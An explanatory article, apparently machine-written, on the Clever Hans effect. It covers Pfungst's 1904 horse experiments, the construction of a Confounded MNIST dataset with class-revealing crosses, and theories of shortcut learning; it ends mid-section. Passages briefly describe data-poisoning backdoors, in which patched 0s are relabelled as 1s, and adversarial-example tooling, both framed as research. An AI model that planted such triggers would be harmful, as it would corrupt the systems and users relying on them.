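# Confounded MNIST and the Clever Hans effect: testing whether a classifier reads the digit or a marker beside it

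## What is the Clever Hans effect?

In machine learning, the Clever Hans effect occurs when a model gets the right answers using a cue unrelated to the task its makers intended. Confounded MNIST is a simple example, deliberately built to show this effect. Each image contains a handwritten digit and a small cross whose position indicates the digit. A classifier trained on these images scores almost perfectly on new images marked the same way, but fails when someone moves the cross. The effect is named after a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic. The experiments that explained the horse's behavior in 1904 had much the same design as the tests researchers now run on such classifiers.

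### The horse and the questioner

Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, spent four years teaching a Russian trotting horse named Hans with wooden pins, a counting frame and a chart of letters. He then showed the horse to visitors, free of charge, in a courtyard in the north of Berlin. Hans answered mainly by tapping with his right forefoot. Asked to add 2/5 and 1/2, he tapped nine times and then ten, for 9/10. He gave the factors of 28, worked out dates, spelled words using a table that assigned each letter a pair of numbers, and picked out the note that spoiled a chord. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911), the main record of the case, reports that experienced educators put the horse at the level of a child of 13 or 14.

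A simple fraud seemed unlikely, because Hans also answered other people while his master, von Osten, was away. The zoologist and traveller Schillings was sceptical until Hans answered him correctly too. The public proposed other explanations, including an exceptional memory, the smell of the questioner, signals from von Osten's slouch hat, and rays from the human brain.

In September 1904 thirteen men, including a circus manager, the director of the Berlin zoo, a sense physiologist and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, met to examine whether the questioner was helping the horse on purpose. One man watched von Osten's head, another his eyes and others his hands, while the circus manager watched his whole body. Nobody saw a signal. Their report of 12 September ruled out tricks, as well as unintentional signs "of the kind which are at present familiar", and recommended a serious investigation. Many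 readers took this to mean that Hans could think, though Stumpf repeatedly pointed out that the commission had never claimed this.

The commission had come close to the decisive test. Schillings gave Hans a number and left, and von Osten, who had not heard it, came back and asked the horse to calculate with it. In five such trials, Hans mostly tapped the original number instead of the result. Pfungst later suspected that the horse had taken its cue from other people in the courtyard who still had the number in mind, though he acknowledged that chance might have played a part. He concluded from such cases that nobody present should know the answer.

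Oskar Pfungst, who worked at Stumpf's institute, ran the follow-up experiments from 13 October to 29 November 1904. He put up a canvas tent in the courtyard to keep out distractions and befriended Hans. Once the horse answered him as readily as it answered von Osten, he varied one condition at a time.

Pfungst first tested whether Hans's answers depended on the questioner knowing the answer. An assistant would show Hans a number card without anyone else, or the assistant, seeing the number, and the questioner would then repeat the trial knowing it. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total. They then repeated the sum with both men knowing the total. Pfungst mixed the two kinds of trial so that nobody could blame the failures on a tired or sulky horse.

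Pfungst next tested whether Hans relied on sight. He fitted the horse with blinders 15 centimetres square, which hid the questioner but left his voice audible, and compared these trials with others in which the questioner stepped forward into view.

| Test | Questioner knew the answer and was in view | Condition removed |
|---|---|---|
| Number cards | 98% of 42 correct | 8% of 49 correct (answer unknown) |
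| Words on placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 (answer unknown) |
| Sum of two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 (answer unknown) |
| Large blinders | 89% of 56 | 6% of 35 (questioner out of sight) |

Across all the tapping tests of the first kind, Hans was right in 90 to 100% of trials when the questioner knew the answer and in at most 10% when the questioner did not.

The blinder trials also show how loose controls can mislead. Hans strained to see the questioner, and in 11 trials with the large blinders Pfungst could not tell whether the horse had succeeded. He classed these as undecided (18% correct). Doubtful trials were a much bigger problem with an earlier, smaller pair of blinders. Hans got 24% right in the 25 trials when he certainly could not see the questioner, but 72% right in the 39 doubtful ones. Von Osten counted the doubtful trials as unseen, which raises the unseen score to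 about half and makes it look as if Hans could often answer without seeing the questioner.

Hans was responding to tiny movements that his questioners didn't know they were making. After asking a question, people bent forward slightly to watch the hoof, which set the horse tapping. When the count reached the number they expected, they jerked their heads slightly upward, and the horse stopped. Pfungst noticed the movements by watching von Osten, then tested his idea by making them deliberately. When he leaned forward without asking anything, Hans tapped. When he asked for 13 but stayed bent until he had counted to 20, Hans tapped 20. When the question was 3 plus 4 and the questioner stayed still until the fourteenth tap, Hans gave 14. Twenty-six tests of this sort had the same result. They are especially strong evidence because the cue indicated a different number from the correct answer,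 and Hans followed the cue.

Hans tapped faster when the answer was a large number, as if to finish a dull job sooner. This was one of the behaviors that had most impressed visitors, and it too was a response to the questioner's movements. Pfungst found that Hans tapped faster the further forward the questioner leaned, and von Osten leaned further when he wanted a large number.

The daily exhibitions could not show whether Hans was calculating or responding to a cue. The questioner knew the answer and stood where Hans could see him, so he jerked his head when Hans reached the right number. Hans would have tapped the same number either way, so more correct answers could not settle the question. Watching more closely was little help, since even a professional trainer of animals missed the movements. Sturm (2016) notes in *The "Horse" Inside* that because nobody detected the cues, many people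 took the demonstrations as valid evidence of the ability.

Evidence against Hans's abilities occasionally turned up when a visitor asked a question without knowing the answer. Hans's admirers claimed that the sensitive animal noticed the questioner's ignorance and lost respect for him. Von Osten could also have asked Hans about something he had never taught him, such as the cube root of 729, which Stumpf suggested. If Hans had correctly tapped nine times, von Osten would have had trouble explaining how the horse knew the answer without a lesson.

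### Classifiers, training sets and test sets

An image classifier is a program that takes in the brightness of every pixel in an image and outputs one label from a fixed list, such as the digits 0 to 9. Its builders supply a training set of images with correct labels, and an algorithm adjusts the program's many internal numbers, called weights, to bring its outputs closer to those labels. Nobody writes down the rule the program uses to choose a label. The builders then run the program on a test set of images that weren't used in training and report its accuracy, which is the fraction of those images it labels correctly.

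MNIST, the standard dataset for this, contains 70,000 small grey-scale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Such images are often classified with a convolutional network. Its first layers pass small filters over the image, each of which responds to a certain local pattern, such as an edge or the end of a stroke. Later layers combine these responses into a score for each digit. The network can be small. For a version of MNIST with a small artifact in the top-left corner of the 8s, *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) trained a network with two convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, in which every unit receives input from the whole layer before it.

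Testing on fresh images guards against overfitting, in which a program does well on the images it trained on and badly on others of the same kind. It doesn't guard against Hans's fault, which was relying on a cue that accompanied the right answer. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) explains that practitioners usually split one collection of data at random into a training part and a test part. Any cue that goes with the label in the first part will therefore go with it in the second. A high score on such a test doesn't show that the program learned to recognize digits, just as Hans's correct answers in von Osten's courtyard didn't show that he could do arithmetic.

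Geirhos and colleagues give a simple example similar to the marked digits. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images in which the stars were always in the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but did no better than random guessing once location no longer matched the class. At least three rules would have passed the first test, namely judging by shape, counting white pixels (the moons were smaller) and checking location, and only images that break the arrangement can tell them apart.

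### How the name reached machine learning

Researchers in animal behaviour continued to use the story of Hans as a caution, and Samhita and Gross (2013) returned to it a century later in *The "Clever Hans Phenomenon" revisited*. Bob Sturm, who studied programs that sort recorded music by genre, was an early user of the story in computing. From 2014 he used the word "horse" for a system that appears to solve a problem but does not. Sturm complained that his field treated agreement with a dataset's labels as proof of musical knowledge. He urged his colleagues to adapt Pfungst's method by designing controlled experiments to test a specific hypothesis about what the system was using.

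The name then spread to computer security. In 2016 Nicolas Papernot and others released a software library called cleverhans. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016), in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, describe it as a set of standard tools for making adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly to make a model err. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the report, explained the link in a set of slides, *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018). The slides credit Sturm for the comparison and argue that adversarial examples show that models, like the horse, can reach right answers for the wrong reason. *Spartan Networks* (2018) credits Papernot with making the term popular, and applies it to the puzzle of models that do well on ordinary images but badly on altered ones that people can still recognise.

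Adversarial examples are less like the Clever Hans effect than they seem. Hans had a visible cue to the answer in front of him at every lesson. An attacker who makes an adversarial example searches for a weakness in a finished model, and the training data need not have contained any such cue.

The current usage, which is closer to the original case of the horse, comes from Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. They took the phrase from psychology, as a name for reliance on spurious correlations, and applied it to models such as one that recognised photographs of horses by a source tag in the corner. They criticised test scores for the same reason Pfungst had criticised exhibitions, since a model that relied on the tag and one that relied on the animal both did excellently on the standard test set.

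The phrase spread quickly. It appeared the same year in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which predicted that such models would fail outside their test sets, and in the title of Hernández-Orallo (2019), *Gazing into Clever Hans machines*. Language researchers also adopted it. The Gradient's *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived* discusses researchers who distrusted their own result when BERT, a language model, scored 77% on a test of understanding arguments, where guessing would give 50%.

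Others extended the term to anomaly detection, where a program has to pick out unusual items instead of naming them. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) describes a model that correctly flagged MNIST digits overlaid with a dotted pattern, but relied on the whole digit as well as the dots. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) again used photographs of horses and showed that an anomaly detector, too, could rely on the watermark in the corner. By the time of *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), the phrase was one of several common names for the same fault, along with "shortcut learning" and "simplicity bias".

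### Spurious features, shortcuts and confounders

Because so many names are in use, the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) proposes fixed definitions for them. In its terms, a task maps some features of the data (the input) to others (the target, here the label). A feature can be anything from a single pixel to the colour of a wing. The relevant input features are the ones the task is meant to depend on. A correlation between the target and any other input feature is spurious. A shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation.

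Under these definitions, a spurious correlation is a property of the data, and a model trained on that data may or may not learn to use it as a shortcut. If a network trained on a dataset full of crosses still classifies digits by their shape, the cross is a spurious feature but the network has not learned a shortcut. A Clever Hans predictor is a model that has learned the shortcut.

The definition depends heavily on what the classifier is intended to do, which can't be determined from the images alone. The survey's running example is a classifier that distinguishes land birds from water birds in photographs where water birds mostly appear in front of water. The background is spurious if the aim is to classify birds by their own characteristics, but relevant if the aim is to classify them by habitat, in which case the plumage is spurious.

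*Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) calls such correlations spurious because they tend to change when real-world data shift. This explains why engineers worry about them, but it is a poor test of what counts as spurious, because it would exclude a cue that never changed even though a model relying on it would still be solving the wrong problem. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* also objects that Ye and colleagues formally treat a spurious feature as one that does not predict the target, which leaves out perfect correlations. The marked digits have such a correlation when the position of the cross always gives the class, since the cross then predicts the label perfectly but is irrelevant to reading the digit.

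The survey divides spurious correlations by origin. World-induced correlations exist before any data is collected. Water birds spend more time on water than other birds, for example, so even a fair sample of photographs would show the correlation. Sampling-induced correlations come from a gap between the world and the dataset. If all the pictures of water birds came from a photographer who signs his work, the signature would correlate with the label only in the dataset. Most sampling-induced correlations are accidental, but some are deliberate. An attacker may plant a visual trigger in the training data, or researchers may add a known false cue to a dataset to study how models respond to it. The cross in Confounded MNIST creates a sampling-induced correlation of this last kind. It is convenient to study because everyone knows where the cue is, which was not true of Hans and is seldom true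 of photographs from the web.

The word "confounded" in the dataset's name has a specific meaning in the study of cause and effect, where a confounder is a common cause that makes two things correlated although neither causes the other. The survey gives a version of the bird example in which a bird's appearance and abilities determine both where it lives and whether it counts as a water bird. These characteristics are the confounder, and they make habitat and label correlated.

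Whoever builds the dataset places the cross according to the label, so the label determines the cross, and the cross is not a common cause of anything. If anything here is a confounder in the strict sense, it is the digit's class, which determines both the shape of the ink and the position of the cross. The horse's cue had the same structure, because the questioner's knowledge of the answer caused him to move his head. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* allows for shortcuts of this kind, in which a model infers a cause from its effect without a confounder. The inference works until someone sets the effect independently of its cause, as Pfungst did when he kept his head down until the fourteenth tap.

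Much of machine learning nevertheless uses "confounder" for the misleading feature and "confounded" for a dataset that contains one. The survey recommends calling the feature a "shortcut" and reserving "confounder" for its causal meaning. Some dataset names, including Confounded MNIST, still follow the older usage, in which "confounded" means only that a spurious feature is correlated with the label.

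## How is the confounded digit dataset built?

Building the confounded version of MNIST takes a few lines of code. The code stamps a small cross on every training image, at a position assigned to that image's digit, and then makes several copies of the test set, each marked differently. The sizes and coordinates used here are examples, and other values would work as well.

### Marking the training images

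An MNIST image shows a white digit on a black background. It is 28 by 28 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 (black) to 255 (white). A suitable marker is a cross of five white pixels, with one in the center and one directly above, below, left and right of it. The cross covers about 0.6% of the image's 784 pixels.

The cross should go where digits seldom have ink, so that it doesn't cover part of a digit or blend into one. Each MNIST digit is scaled to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels, then centred in the frame by its centre of mass. This leaves a mostly black margin about four pixels wide, though a digit with most of its ink on one side can extend into it. The builder can check a proposed position by counting the training images that have ink there.

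Each digit's cross has its own place in the margin, with five places along the top edge and five along the bottom. With rows and columns numbered from 0, the crosses for the digits 0 to 4 are centred in row 1, at columns 1, 7, 13, 19 and 25. The crosses for 5 to 9 use the same columns in row 26. The builder also reserves an eleventh place, halfway down the left edge at row 13 and column 1, which no digit uses in training.

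The builder then goes through the 60,000 training images and stamps a cross on each one at the place for its label. Every 3 gets a cross towards the top right, and every 7 gets one in the middle of the bottom edge. The whole procedure, including the test versions, looks like this:

```
place(d) = row 1,  column 1 + 6*d         if d is 0 to 4
           row 26, column 1 + 6*(d - 5)   if d is 5 to 9
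neutral  = row 13, column 1

stamp(image, p):
    copy the image
    set the pixel at p and its four neighbours to 255
    return the copy

for each training image x with label y:
    training set   <-  stamp(x, place(y)), label y

for each test image x with label y:
    a = a random digit other than y
    b = a random digit, y included
    matched        <-  stamp(x, place(y)), label y
    marker-absent  <-  x,                  label y
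    neutral-place  <-  stamp(x, neutral),  label y
    conflict       <-  stamp(x, place(a)), label y
    random-place   <-  stamp(x, place(b)), label y
```

The builder of Confounded MNIST never changes a label, which distinguishes the dataset from a similar-looking type of attack. *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks* (2019) describes a training set in which half the zeros have an x-shaped patch, three pixels wide, in the top-left corner and are relabelled as 1s. A network can fit those labels only by using the patch, because the digits are still shaped like 0s. This creates a backdoor, a hidden fault that an attacker can trigger later by adding the patch to an image. In Confounded MNIST, a 3 with a cross is still labelled 3, so a network could fit every label by reading the digits and ignoring the crosses.

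### Marking the test images

The five test versions use the same 10,000 images and labels, and differ only in the cross. The same handwritten 3 would appear in them as follows.

| Test version | Where the cross goes | Cross on this 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | The place for the image's own class | Row 1, column 19 |
| Marker-absent | Nowhere | None |
| Neutral-place | The place no class used in training | Row 13, column 1 |
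| Conflict | The place for a different class | Row 26, column 13 (the place for 7), for example |
| Random-place | Any of the ten training places, with equal chances | Row 1, column 1 (the place for 0), for example |

The correct answer is 3 in every row. In the conflict test, the cross indicates a wrong answer, as Pfungst did when he stayed bent over until Hans had tapped too many times. In the random-place test, about one image in ten gets the cross for its own class by chance, so roughly 1,000 of the 10,000 images are still matched and the other 9,000 are in conflict.

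The marker-absent and neutral-place tests both remove the clue to the class, but only the neutral-place test keeps the cross of five white pixels in the image. Every training image contained a cross, so an image without one is unusual whatever digit it shows.

Random choices should stay fixed once made, so that every network faces the same test. *FoAViS* (2026), for example, trains a vision system to find a digit among stray letters on a large canvas. It draws new positions each time it loads a training image, but ties the layout of each validation image to its index number, so all models see the same validation images.

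### Three designs that fit the same description

"Digits with a small cross that gives away the class" could describe three datasets. In the position design, built above, the cross looks the same for every class, but its position depends on the class. In the one-class design, only images of one class have a cross. In the appearance design, every image has a marker in the same place, and the marker's shape or brightness depends on the class.

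Identifying one of ten equally common digits takes log₂ 10, or about 3.32, bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. In the position design, the location of the cross supplies all 3.32 bits. Its presence and shape supply none, because every image has the same cross. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) uses an even smaller marker, a single pixel beside the digit, and the pixel's location also depends on the class.

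Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, used the one-class design. They took 5,000 MNIST images, kept a tenth for testing, and added a watermark to every 6 in the training part. They did this three times, with a horizontal stripe in a fixed place, a dotted line whose location varied, and a small signature in the bottom-right corner. A marker like this reveals only whether the digit is a 6. With ten equally common digits that is worth

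−0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47 bits,

about a seventh of what the position design gives away. A network trained on these images still has to read the digits to tell the other nine classes apart.

In the one-class design, the marker reveals much more about the labels when there are only two classes. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) adds a 5-by-5-pixel white square to the top-left corner of every training picture of an automobile and to no picture of a cat, so the presence or absence of the square is enough to label every training image.

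One-class datasets also need different test images. Only the 6s had a cross in training, so a conflict test puts that cross on other digits. No other class has a cross to put on a 6, so the closest equivalent is to remove the 6's own, since a training image without a cross was always one of the other nine digits. Because the cross has only one place, the random-place test instead adds it to some images regardless of digit, and the result depends on how many images receive it.

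Schnake and colleagues added the watermark to 20% of their test images, drawn evenly from all classes. *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks*, which used a three-pixel artifact in the corner of the 8s as its marker, compared a test set with no marked images to one in which every image was marked. It notes that accuracy for any proportion in between follows by linear interpolation. A network that loses 50 percentage points when every image is marked would therefore lose only 10 when a fifth are, even though the fault is the same. Scores from the two kinds of test set are therefore not directly comparable.

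In the appearance design, the marker might be a plus sign for 0, an x for 1 and so on, or a single cross in ten shades of grey. *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (2026) surrounds each image with a four-pixel-wide border in one of ten class colors. The marker's appearance can supply all 3.32 bits of class information and its position supplies none, so moving the marker doesn't create a conflict with the digit. To create one, the builder has to swap in the shape, shade or color of another class.

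In this design, the marker's location can vary without giving any information about the label. *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018) put a patch of 4 by 4 pixels in a randomly chosen corner of each image in Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in ten classes. The patch's shade depended on the label in the training set and was random in the test set, as in the digit dataset Decoy MNIST. Because the patches appear in different corners, a reader might mistake this for the position design. The marker can also be much larger than a patch. Hidayat (2026), in *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, placed MNIST digits on backgrounds from CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs.

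Two of these works also test the network on the marker alone. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* uses images that contain only the class pixel, and *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* puts the colored borders around plain grey. A network that still classifies these images correctly must be using the marker, since they contain no digit or object.

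### How strictly the marker follows the label

The builder need not mark every training image. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* sorts datasets into three types by how strictly the spurious feature goes with a class:

- **Perfect:** the feature occurs in only one class, and in every image of that class.
- **Semi-perfect:** the feature occurs in only one class, but not necessarily in every image of it.
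- **Soft:** the correlation may be incomplete even within a single class.

The position design above is perfect for each place separately, because the cross at row 1, column 19 appears on every 3 and on no other digit. It would be semi-perfect if the builder left some 3s unmarked, and soft if the cross for 3 sometimes appeared on a 5.

*Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies* added a marker to 70% of the 8s in the training set and to no other digit, so every marked image was an 8. The absence of the marker was also informative, since only about 3% of unmarked images were 8s, compared with 10% of all images.

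Each training image gets a border in the color of its own class with probability ρ, and otherwise in a random wrong color. If the classes are equally common, a rule based only on border color would label a fraction ρ of the training images correctly. At ρ = 0.9, for example, it would mislabel one image in ten, and a network could reduce its training error further by also learning something about the object.

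The share of marked images also affects which test exposes the fault. In the textbook example, every automobile had the white square, and the model failed when the square was missing. The network in *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies* was trained on many unmarked 8s and did well on clean images, so testing only without the marker would have missed the fault. It lost about 30% of its accuracy when the marker appeared on every test image.

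*Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) varied the number of marked training images from none to 5,000, including counts as low as 1, 3 and 5. MNIST has about 6,000 training images of each digit, so at the highest count most images of the chosen class carried the marker.

### Other choices that change the result

The size and brightness of the cross affect how easily a network can detect it. If the builder draws a dim cross by overwriting pixels with a grey value, it will darken any white stroke underneath. Keeping the brighter of the digit's value and the cross's value at each pixel avoids this.

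The kind of marker matters even when the share of marked images stays the same. *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies* repeated its MNIST experiment with three alternatives to the corner artifact: blurring the digit, shifting its color and removing its lower part. Accuracy fell most for the artifact and the missing lower part, which both affect one area of the image. The paper attributes this to how easily this kind of network can pick up a local change, for instance with a single convolutional filter. A result obtained with a cross may therefore overstate the same network's response to a feature spread over the whole image.

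A marker that overlaps the digit can make a test hard to interpret. A cross on top of a stroke might make one digit look like another, so even a network that had never learned the crosses could make a mistake. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* deliberately used a pattern for the zeros that overlapped with the core feature of another digit. Confounded MNIST is meant to keep the two cues apart. A builder can measure how much the crosses interfere with the digits by running a network trained on plain MNIST on all five test versions. If its accuracy hardly changes, the crosses are not hiding much of the digits.

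Many training programs randomly shift or crop images to add variety, which can cut off a cross near the edge. The builder should stamp the cross after these changes. Otherwise, some training images will lack the cross, and it will no longer correlate perfectly with the digit as intended.

The last choice is how to mark the validation set, the images held back from training and used to decide when to stop or which settings to keep. If the builder stamps all 60,000 training images and then splits off 5,000 for validation, those images are marked the same way as the rest, so selection doesn't favor a network that reads the digits. Validation images with random crosses would favor such a network, but they would also give the builder information about the fault, which someone with a real dataset would probably lack.

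Unmarked validation images are a less reliable safeguard. *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies* gave its imagined user only clean images, up to 700 per class, to represent someone who downloads a finished model without its training data. The original network looked accurate on these images, and the user had no marked ones on which it would fail. An experiment's report should therefore state how both the validation and test images were marked.

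### Other datasets with the same name

"Confounded MNIST" can also refer to a dataset with no crosses, in which the brightness of the background goes with the label. Mao and Little (2024), in *Mechanism Learning*, built one from the digits 2 and 6. They first draw a hidden number *u* for each image, which affects both the label and the brightness. The probability that the label is 6 is

q^u / (q^u + (1 − q)^u), with q = 0.8.

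The chance of a 6 rather than a 2 is 50% when *u* is 0, 80% when *u* is 1 and 20% when *u* is −1. A larger *u* also makes the whole image brighter, by up to 100 of the 255 grey levels, so the 6s tend to have brighter backgrounds than the 2s. Setting q to 0.5 removes the link between digit and brightness, because both digits are then equally likely whatever the value of *u*.

The correlation is imperfect, since a 2 can have a bright background, but it can still mislead a classifier. Mao and Little trained a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image by looking up the most similar training images. It scored 95% on test images with the correlation intact and 74% on test images with it broken. Guessing would score about 50%.

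Unlike the dataset with crosses, this one is confounded in the strict causal sense, with *u* as the confounder. An earlier paper, *Causal bootstrapping* (2019), also calls its brightness dataset confounded, although the brightness depends on the digit label.

Other papers use "confounded" for colored digits. *Right for the Right Concept* (2020) calls ColorMNIST, where each digit has its own color in training, a "well known confounded toy data set", and *Learning by Self-Explaining* (2023) calls it "another confounded variation" of MNIST. An accuracy reported for "confounded MNIST" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which feature followed the label, how strictly, and what happened to it in the test set.

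## Why does a network learn the cross instead of the digit?

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower its loss, a number that measures how badly its outputs fit the labels. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, which for each image is −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct digit. This falls towards zero as p approaches 1. In Confounded MNIST, a network that read only the crosses could bring p close to 1 on every training image, and so could a large enough network that read only the digits. Both would have almost the same training loss, so a network can minimize the loss without learning the digit.

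*Gradient Starvation* (2020) retells a thought experiment about a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network could fit the book perfectly by learning chess or by learning to follow the arrows, but only learning chess would help it play a game outside the book.

Something other than fit to the training data must determine whether the network learns the cross or the digit. Much of the research looks at how large the weights for each rule have to be and how quickly training reaches them.

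### A linear example with two features

The simplest case has two classes and two input numbers. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the inputs be

x = (ya, yb),

where a is the strength of the digit feature and b the strength of the cross, both positive. The sign of either input gives away the label. A linear classifier multiplies the inputs by weights w₁ and w₂, adds the results and answers with the sign of the sum. Multiplying that sum by y gives the margin, which is positive when the answer is right. Since y² = 1,

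margin = y(w₁ya + w₂yb) = w₁a + w₂b.

Many weights give a margin of 1. The pair (1/a, 0) uses only the digit and (0, 1/b) uses only the cross. To find the smallest, measure the size of the weights by their length, √(w₁² + w₂²). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, w₁a + w₂b is at most the length of w times the length of (a, b). A margin of 1 therefore needs weights of length at least 1/√(a² + b²), and they can only be that short if they point in the same direction as (a, b). Scaling them to give a margin of exactly 1 yields

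w = (a, b) / (a² + b²).

If the cross is three times as strong as the digit, with a = 1 and b = 3, the weights are (0.1, 0.3). The digit then contributes 0.1 to the margin and the cross contributes 0.9, so the cross would determine the prediction whenever the two disagreed. The weights would have length 1 if the classifier used only the digit, 0.333 if it used only the cross, and 0.316 if it used both. Adding the digit to a classifier that already uses the cross therefore shortens the weights by only about 5%.

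The builder doesn't have to ask for small weights. Training usually works by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a short way in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. In this example, every training image pushes the weights in the direction (a, b), so weights that start at zero point that way throughout training. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the general result that if a linear model can separate the classes, training it on cross-entropy brings its weights towards the direction of the max-margin solution, the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1.

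Averaging all the training 3s gives a rough comparison of how strong the cross and the digit are, though real images have no single number for the digit's strength. The cross stays fully white in the average, while the digit blurs because people write their 3s differently.

### Gradient starvation

A network with ten outputs computes a score for each digit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by their total. The derivative of the loss with respect to the correct digit's score is then

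p − 1.

With cross-entropy loss, the error signal for the correct digit's score is p − 1, where p is the probability the network assigns to that digit. Gradient descent multiplies this signal by other quantities to calculate how far to move each weight that feeds into the score. The signal is −0.5 when p is 0.5 and −0.01 when p is 0.99, regardless of which feature raised p. If the cross alone raises p to 0.99, the weights that could have learned to detect the digit's strokes also receive a signal fifty times smaller than at 0.5, even if they don't yet detect anything useful.

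In the two-feature example, the classifier may have learned little about the digit by then. With two classes, a probability of 99% requires a margin of log 99, or about 4.6. If a = 1 and b = 3, the digit contributes a tenth of that margin. The digit alone would give a probability of only 61%, compared with 98% for the cross alone.

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named this effect gradient starvation. They analyzed a class in which every example has one feature but only a fraction λ of the examples also have a second. Neither feature occurs in the other class, so both are completely reliable. Suppose training stops when the network is at least 1 − δ confident about every example of the class. Under some simplifying assumptions, its confidence in an example with only the second feature is then at most

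1 / (1 + (δ / (1 − δ))^λ).

If a tenth of the examples have the second feature, the limit is 61% when training stops at 99% confidence, and only 72% when it stops at 99.99%. Confounded MNIST has a similar imbalance, because the cross for 7 appears on every 7, but only some 7s have a bar through them.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues also tried this with photographs of cats and dogs, making the dogs brighter and the cats darker. A standard network scored 100% on the training images and on test images altered the same way, but 43.2% on unaltered test images, where guessing would give about 50%. So the network relied on brightness, even though the training images also showed the animals' shapes. This result alone doesn't show that starvation was the reason.

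*Gradient Starvation* formally defines the effect. One feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. The two-feature example fits this definition because the digit's share of the margin is a² / (a² + b²), which shrinks as b grows. The paper proves that starvation occurs in very wide networks with two classes when training couples a stronger feature with a weaker one.

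It also demonstrates the effect in a small network with 500 hidden units, trained on points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the two classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After the points were shifted slightly so that a line could just separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, several common forms of regularization and a different optimizer didn't restore the curved boundary.

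The paper's experiment with colored digits is less clear evidence of starvation. The network scored 91.1% in training and 23.7% on test images where the link between color and label was mostly reversed. But a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a network that read the digits perfectly could score only 75%. Color agreed with the label in 80 to 90% of the training images, so it was the better predictor, and a network would have used it even without starvation.

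Gradient starvation can also be useful. If the strongest feature is still reliable in the test data, a network that stops learning once it finds that feature is less likely to fit accidental details of the training images.

### Simplicity bias

Gradient starvation explains why learning slows down once a network has a good feature, but it doesn't explain which feature the network learns first. One explanation for the order is simplicity bias, the tendency of ordinary training to find simple rules before complicated ones.

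*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary that a classifier needs to get the best accuracy from it. One piece is enough if all positive examples lie to the right of zero and all negative ones to the left, but the classifier needs four if the classes alternate along the line in five bands. By this measure the cross is about as simple as a feature can be. The pixel at row 1, column 19 is white on every 3 and black on almost every other digit, so a single weight on that pixel nearly separates the 3s from the rest.

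In one experiment, Shah and colleagues placed an MNIST digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph in each image, with a 0 above a car in one class and a 1 above a truck in the other. Either half was enough to tell the classes apart, and a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy. To find out which half a network was using, the researchers replaced one half of each test image with the same half of a randomly chosen image. Four standard image networks gave essentially the same outputs when the photographs were randomized, but scored no better than chance when the digits were randomized. The networks relied on the digit, which was the simpler feature here, and ignored the photograph, just as a network can learn a cross and ignore the digit.

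The effect persisted in artificial data with one simple feature and 249 complex ones. Networks still relied only on the simple feature when it could predict only 95% of labels and several complex features could each predict all of them, and they scored about 95% on test data. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature, the same kinds of network scored 100%, so they could learn the complex ones.

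These networks did not use the complex features at all, whereas the linear classifier kept a small weight on the digit. A likely reason is that the linear classifier receives the digit feature as one of its two inputs. A real network has to learn its digit detectors from pixels over many training steps, and may never do so if the error signal shrinks early.

Most of this evidence comes from data designed so that each feature is easy to identify. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) criticize earlier work for this in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, and give a general definition of a feature for networks with one hidden layer. For deeper networks and ordinary photographs, it is often hard to say in advance which of two features is simpler.

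### Signal strength and noise

*Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* looks for measurable properties that make a network favor one feature over another. It uses ten drawn features: three shapes, three textures and four colored circles. Each class pairs two features, such as a plus sign and a blue circle, so either one identifies the class. The 45 possible pairs make nine datasets of five classes each. The researchers trained ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 18 layers, on 300 images per class in each dataset and averaged the results of five training runs.

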